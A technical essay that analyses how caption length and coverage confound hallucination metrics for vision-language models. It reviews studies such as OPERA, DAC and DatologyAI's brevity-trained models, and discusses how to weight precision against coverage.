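### Two token caps in earlier work

By 2023, researchers were already using token limits to control for length. *OPERA* (2023), which changes how a model chooses between candidate texts, reports CHAIR scores with limits of 512 and 64 tokens. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR_s from 48.8% to 44.6% at 512 tokens and from 18.8% to 14.2% at 64. Many later papers, including *VIGOR*, followed this convention.

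*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two limits and also reports coverage and average length. Its method retrains LLaVA with the image tokens numbered from the edges to the centre instead of row by row, so that no part of the image is far from the prompt.

| Token budget | Model | Average words | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Coverage |
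|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Unmodified LLaVA | 97.2 | 46.2 | 12.9 | 80.3 |
| 512 | Retrained | 96.6 | 43.0 | 11.5 | 80.4 |
| 64 | Unmodified LLaVA | 54.9 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 |
| 64 | Retrained | 54.5 | 18.2 | 5.4 | 66.7 |

The two length limits work well because both models naturally write captions of about the same length. Neither shorter captions nor lower coverage can explain the improvement, although it is small, at 16 of 500 captions with the higher limit and 14 with the lower one. Shortening the unmodified model's captions lowered CHAIR_s by 25 points, about eight times as much as the retraining did.

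Xing and colleagues also tested OPERA, using the same pair of token limits as the original paper. At the 64-token limit, it lowered CHAIR_s by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.6 in the original paper.

Their coverage figures allow a rough check on Sandhu and colleagues' method. Cutting the unmodified captions lowered coverage by 14 points, CHAIR_s by 25 and CHAIR_i by 6.7. At that rate, cutting them enough to lose 8 points of coverage would lower CHAIR_s by about 14 points and CHAIR_i by about 4. Sandhu and colleagues' method also lost 8 points of coverage, and it lowered CHAIR_s by 14 points and CHAIR_i by 6. The two groups used different images and limits, and possibly different definitions of coverage, so the close match on CHAIR_s may be partly luck. Still, it gives little reason to think that the method lowers CHAIR_s more than plain cutting does for the same loss of coverage.

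A low cap can also show where in a caption a method reduces hallucination. Wu and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes. They scored captions written with and without it, first in full and then cut to their first 64 tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, the method lowered CHAIR_s from 57.6% to 35.8% on full captions and from 43.4% to 30.8% on the cut ones, and F1 rose slightly both times. For Qwen-VL, it lowered CHAIR_s from 50.8% to 38% on full captions but only from 30.4% to 28.4% on the cut ones, and CHAIR_i rose slightly.

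The Qwen-VL result could mean that the method mainly shortened the captions or that it prevented errors late in them. Cutting captions at 64 tokens removes the part where most models hallucinate most, so it can hide a real improvement there. A higher cap can keep that part, but it can't control for length when a model stops before reaching the cap.

In such cases, reporting caption length beside an uncapped score helps readers judge how much of the improvement could come from shortening. For example, the method in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lowered CHAIR_s from 53% to 29% while captions shrank from 96 words to 88. By the earlier calculation, that much shortening alone would lower CHAIR_s only to about 50%.

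An unreported difference in caption length can have a large effect on hallucination scores. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* uses an adjustable stopping rule, and its usual setting gave LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR_s of 41%. Two rival methods had published scores of about 25%, with no length or coverage reported. When the researchers made the method stop sooner, CHAIR_s dropped to 23.5%, slightly better than both rivals, but captions shrank from 85 words to 54 and coverage fell from 77.3% to 55%.

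One way to prevent this is to set a minimum coverage before comparing hallucination scores. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) considers only settings that keep at least 95% of the unmodified model's coverage. Sandhu and colleagues' method kept about 90%, so this rule would have excluded it.

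## Scores that correct for length or reward coverage

A coverage minimum limits which results evaluators may compare, but the hallucination score still depends on how much a model says. Two studies from the summer of 2026 changed the score instead. One counted hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens. The other reported coverage alongside precision, defined as the share of a caption's checkable claims that are correct.

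### Hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens

*Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents DAC, a method that adjusts a model's internal representations as it generates text, without retraining. If a token's representation changes sharply from one layer to the next, DAC adds a fifth of the earlier layer's representation to the later layer's. If the representation changes sharply from one token to the next, DAC moves the new token's representation 30% of the way back towards the previous token's.

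With DAC, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s on COCO images fell from 47.6% to 28.2% and its CHAIR_i from 13.3% to 7.3%. But the average caption length also fell, from 99.7 to 88.9, and coverage from 80.6% to 72.0%. To check whether the shorter captions explained the improvement, Yu and colleagues divided the hallucinated mentions by the length of the text. For N captions, where caption n has h_n hallucinated mentions and T_n tokens, they calculated two rates:

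corpus-level rate = 100 × Σ h_n ÷ Σ T_n

per-answer average = (100 ÷ N) × Σ (h_n ÷ T_n)

The corpus-level rate fell from 1.12 to 0.58 hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens, a 48% drop. The per-answer average fell from 1.03 to 0.66, a 36% drop.

The two rates differ because long captions count for more at the corpus level. Without DAC, the corpus-level rate was higher, so longer captions tended to have more hallucinated mentions per token. The corpus-level rate was lower with DAC, so shorter captions tended to have more hallucinated mentions per token. DAC therefore seems to have helped most with long captions.

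Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement isn't simply a result of shorter output. However, a rate per token can fall while the number of errors stays the same. If a caption has two hallucinated objects in 50 tokens, its rate is 4.0 per 100 tokens. Adding 50 tokens about the mood of the scene, with no mention of objects, lowers the rate to 2.0. A model that cuts such filler therefore gets a worse score for the same two errors.

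The corpus-level rate equals CHAIR_i multiplied by the number of object mentions per 100 tokens, so dividing the published rates by CHAIR_i provides a check for filler. This gives about 8.4 object mentions per 100 tokens without DAC and 7.9 with it. Mentions per 100 tokens fell by only 6%, while CHAIR_i fell by 45%, so filler explains very little of DAC's result.

Filler would matter much more for VCD, another method in the same tests, which compares a model's predictions for the original image with its predictions for a distorted copy. On Qwen-VL-Chat, VCD made captions 6.6 times as long, but coverage fell from 53.4% to 47.9% and CHAIR_i rose from 5.3% to 12.3%. If mentions of real objects fell in proportion to coverage, the captions had more than twice as many hallucinated mentions as before but only about a third as many per token. A score per 100 tokens would therefore show a large improvement.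 VCD probably produced poor text in this set-up, since it also lowered the model's score on a test of open-ended answers from 71.5 to 29.4.

Dividing by length doesn't correct for early stopping either. The constructed model from the first section makes five mentions, with error rates of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. If each mention takes ten tokens, the model averages 1.34 hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens when it names all five objects, and 0.35 when it stops after the first two. Stopping early lowers the score by almost three quarters, although the model is no better at recognising objects.

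Comparing DAC with simply shortening the captions is more informative. Xing and colleagues' unmodified LLaVA started from nearly the same scores, and those scores fell when its captions were shorter. At that rate, shortening captions enough to lose 8.6 points of coverage, the same loss as DAC's, would lower CHAIR_s by about 15 points and CHAIR_i by about 4. DAC lowered them by 19 and 6, so it probably does more than shortening would, but the margin is much smaller than the halved rate per token suggests.

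DAC also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 87.3%. The starting score may have been unusually low, which would make the gain weaker evidence of better recognition. Yue and colleagues measured 86.9% for LLaVA-1.5 with no such method. On four newer models, DAC changed POPE accuracy by 0.3 points or less.

### Training a model to be brief

DatologyAI wanted short answers for a different reason, to save computing costs. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, it tested models that had learned to be brief from their training data, with no length limit or penalty when they answered.

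An earlier DatologyAI paper, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), describes that data. DatologyAI started with MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of about 10 million single-image examples. Its creators had used open models to rewrite existing annotations into longer answers, often with step-by-step reasoning. DatologyAI removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the mix of tasks and added synthetic examples. It then trained models in pairs, one on the curated data and a baseline on the original data. Both models in a pair had the same components and were trained on 25 billion tokens.

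Because only the data differed, any difference within a pair comes from the curation. That still leaves the question of whether the curated models were more accurate or just gave answers that were easier to score. DatologyAI addressed this with a regression on about a million answers from 18 tests:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + c × curated + f(length) + benchmark + model size

Here "curated" is 1 for the curated models and 0 for the baseline, f is a flexible curve, and the last two terms adjust for test difficulty and model size. The coefficient c is the difference between curated and baseline models with the same answer length, test and model size. Converted to percentage points, the curated models' advantage was 17.55 (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 21.8).

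This kind of correction has a precedent in text chat. DatologyAI cites Dubois and colleagues (2024), who adjusted an automatic benchmark for answer length and found that its agreement with human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

But the 17.55-point gap is weak evidence about hallucination in captions. Without length correction the gap was almost the same, at 17.1 points, because most of the tests need an answer of only a few tokens. Much of the gap comes from tests in which the model must mark where an object is. At the largest size, about 4 billion parameters, the curated model scored 78% on these tests and the baseline 23%, largely because the baseline often failed to produce valid coordinates. On captioning, the scores were 85% and 78%. The regression also matches answers by length within a test, not by image, so one model's long answers may be about harder images than the other's.

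DatologyAI also checked whether the curated models were brief because they refused to answer, since a refusal is short and contains no hallucinated objects. Simple text matching flagged about 13,500 answers as possible refusals, but a language model judged only about 5% of those to be real refusals. The curated models almost never refused on the standard tests, and at least 98% of each length gap came from shorter answers rather than more refusals.

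### Counting claims instead of words

For captions, DatologyAI measured precision on DetailCaps, a set of 4,870 images with three detailed reference captions each. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 split every caption into separate factual claims and compared them with the references. It labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or unverifiable, the last for things like mood that the references don't address. The score is:

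precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + unsupported claims)

Filler has no effect on this score because it makes no checkable claims. DatologyAI first tried a cheaper method, measuring the share of a caption's content words that appeared in the references. Of the 14 models, Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest precision by word matching (31.3%) and the highest by the judge's scores (87.9%).

Qwen3.5-4B's captions averaged 5,229 characters and included planning notes such as "Identify the main subject". Word matching counted words like "identify" and "subject" as errors when they weren't in the references. The judge ignored these words and found about 18 claims per caption, compared with 13.3 for InternVL3.5-4B, whose captions were one seventh as long. Across the 14 models, the correlation between length and the hallucination rate was 0.94 under word matching, but counting claims removed the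 link between length and precision.

To measure coverage, DatologyAI used *CAPability* (2025), a benchmark meant to test whether captions are both correct and thorough. According to *CycleCap* (2026), which also uses it, CAPability covers nine aspects of an image, including objects, colours, spatial relations and camera angle, with about 1,000 human-annotated images for each. For each caption, DatologyAI gave a judge one annotated item, such as "arch" or "stain", and asked whether the caption mentioned it.

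The table compares the curated model and the baseline at about 2 billion parameters. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Curated | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on DetailCaps | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Coverage on CAPability | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| Characters per DetailCaps caption | 993 | 2,449 |
| Hallucinated mentions per caption | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Hallucinated mentions per 1,000 characters | 1.99 | 1.00 |

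The curated model did slightly better than the baseline on precision and coverage, with captions 59% shorter. It made fewer errors per caption but twice as many per character, so a score that counts errors per 100 tokens would probably rank the baseline well ahead.

DatologyAI split the drop of 0.47 hallucinated mentions into a part due to length and a part due to the rate per character. With n for length and r for the rate:

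change = (n_curated − n_baseline) × r_baseline + n_curated × (r_curated − r_baseline)

The length part is −1.46 and the rate part is +0.99. DatologyAI concludes that the curated model hallucinates less only because it says less, and describes the two models as similarly reliable per character. The second claim is inconsistent with DatologyAI's own figures, because a rate part of +0.99 means that the rate doubled.

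The first conclusion depends on measuring length in characters. If the hallucinated mentions are the claims that the judge marked as unsupported, the precision scores imply about 11.9 checkable claims per caption for the curated model and 13.2 for the baseline. The captions lost more than half their characters but only about a tenth of their claims. Splitting the change by claims instead of characters attributes −0.26 to fewer claims and −0.21 to a smaller share of wrong claims. On this rough estimate, brevity explains a little over half of the drop.

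### A judge that never sees the image

All of these precision figures come from comparing text with other text. DatologyAI checked 200 of the judge's decisions by hand against the images and found them mostly sound, but the judge had access only to the references, not the images. If a reference describes a blue car as yellow, a caption that correctly describes it as blue loses a point.

It also matters who wrote the references, because if models wrote some of them, a caption that repeats one of the models' hallucinations would count as correct. DatologyAI calls the references human. In the abstract of *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) say that human experts, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro annotated the benchmark, but in their list of contributions they credit only the two models.

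References are also incomplete. In one of DatologyAI's examples, Qwen3.5-4B described graffiti of the Monopoly character and mentioned a wooden beam on the left. The judge marked the beam as unsupported because no reference mentioned one. The beam may well be in the image, but a judge that receives only text can't check.

This problem is worse for detailed captions, because annotators are more likely to leave out small or background objects than obvious ones. Suppose a photograph contains ten objects, the annotators listed six, and two captions describe it without mistakes. The short caption names four of the listed objects, and the detailed one names all six plus three real objects that aren't on the list.

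| Constructed caption | Real objects named | Measured precision | Measured coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Detailed | 9 | 67% | 100% | 80% |

The detailed caption names more than twice as many real objects, but a third of all the objects it names count as hallucinated, and the two captions get the same F1.

How often a real object is counted as a hallucination depends on the benchmark. With CHAIR, this can happen only within COCO's 80 categories, and Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling of POPE suggests that missing labels are uncommon there. DetailCaps and CCEval accept objects of any kind, so the error can occur in many more cases. The curated model's 1.8-point lead in precision is about 4.5 times the variation between training runs, but some of that lead could come from shorter captions mentioning fewer details that the references omit.

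Coverage scores also depend on what someone chose to record. A caption that describes everything except the stain on the wall gets no credit on CAPability if "stain" is the annotated item. CapsBench, another benchmark that *CycleCap* uses, has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about an image from the caption alone, so the score depends on which questions its creators thought of.

### Choosing a weight

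Reporting precision and coverage together rules out the easiest ways to inflate a score. Stopping early lowers coverage, listing likely objects lowers precision, and filler changes neither. But both numbers have to come from the same captions. DatologyAI measured precision on one set of images and coverage on another, so its results can't show whether the high-precision captions also left things out.

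Separate precision and coverage scores also don't always show which model is better. DatologyAI counted the share of DetailCaps captions with a precision of at least 70%, which was 90.1% for its curated 2B model and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-2B. Qwen3.5-2B had higher coverage, at 80.3% compared with 67.2%. (The curated model's coverage is higher here than in the earlier table because DatologyAI averaged the nine aspects differently.) Qwen3.5-2B leads by 80.1 to 78.6 on a plain average of the two scores, but the curated model leads by 82.5 to 80.0 if precision counts twice as much as coverage.

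F1 has the same problem, because giving precision and coverage equal importance is also a choice. The general version, F_β, treats coverage as β times as important as precision, and OPOPE uses it with β set to 0.2. The table shows F_β at four values of β, calculated from the published results for DAC on LLaVA-1.5 with 1 minus CHAIR_i as the precision.

| β | LLaVA-1.5 | With DAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.4 | 91.7 |
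| 0.5 | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| 1 (F1) | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 81.8 | 75.4 |

DAC improves the score if β is below about 0.7 and lowers it otherwise. This threshold is approximate because CHAIR_i counts every repeat of a real object as another correct mention. Counting each object once would lower both precision scores and could raise the threshold above 1, in which case DAC would also improve F1.

F1 can reverse the original length problem and favour a weaker model for giving a longer answer. In the constructed examples from the first section, one model made half as many errors as the other at every position. Suppose the image has six annotated objects. If the better model stops after two mentions, its precision is 98% and its coverage 33%, for an F1 of 49%. If the weaker model continues to five, its precision is 87% and its coverage 72%, for an F1 of 79%. CHAIR would instead favour the model that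 stopped early, but neither result depends much on which model recognises objects better.

### What users prefer

If no weight is neutral, the weight chosen should reflect what people want from a caption. This literature has little evidence about that, and most of it is old. Visually impaired people in MacLeod and colleagues' 2017 study disagreed, which suggests that one weight won't suit everyone, even within a group that relies on captions.

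Rohrbach and colleagues also cite the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge of 2017, whose human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. That favours a β below 1 but doesn't show how far below. Judges comparing descriptions of film clips may also want something different from a person who can't see the picture and relies on the description alone.

The crowd ratings that Rohrbach and colleagues collected also show that people care about correctness, but they can't be used to set its weight in a score. To compare the ratings with automatic scores, the researchers added CHAIR to a standard caption score without looking for the best balance between the two.

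*CapArena* (2025) collected a much larger set of preferences for detailed captions, with more than 6,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two captions. It found that leading models such as GPT-4o matched or exceeded human writers. Each choice reflects errors, omissions and style together. An evaluator could estimate a weight from these choices by counting the errors and omissions in each pair of captions and measuring how much each affected the choice.

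Even a rough weighting of correct details against false ones would help to settle some comparisons. DAC's published figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 lost about 1.2 mentions of real objects for every hallucinated mention that DAC removed. In DatologyAI's test, the curated model's captions lost about two supported claims, relative to the baseline's, for every unsupported claim they avoided. A user who would give up one and a half correct details to avoid one false one should welcome DAC but prefer the baseline's captions to the curated model's, at least on content. The baseline's captions are also about 1,450 characters longer, so they take longer to hear through a screen reader, which neither precision nor coverage measures.
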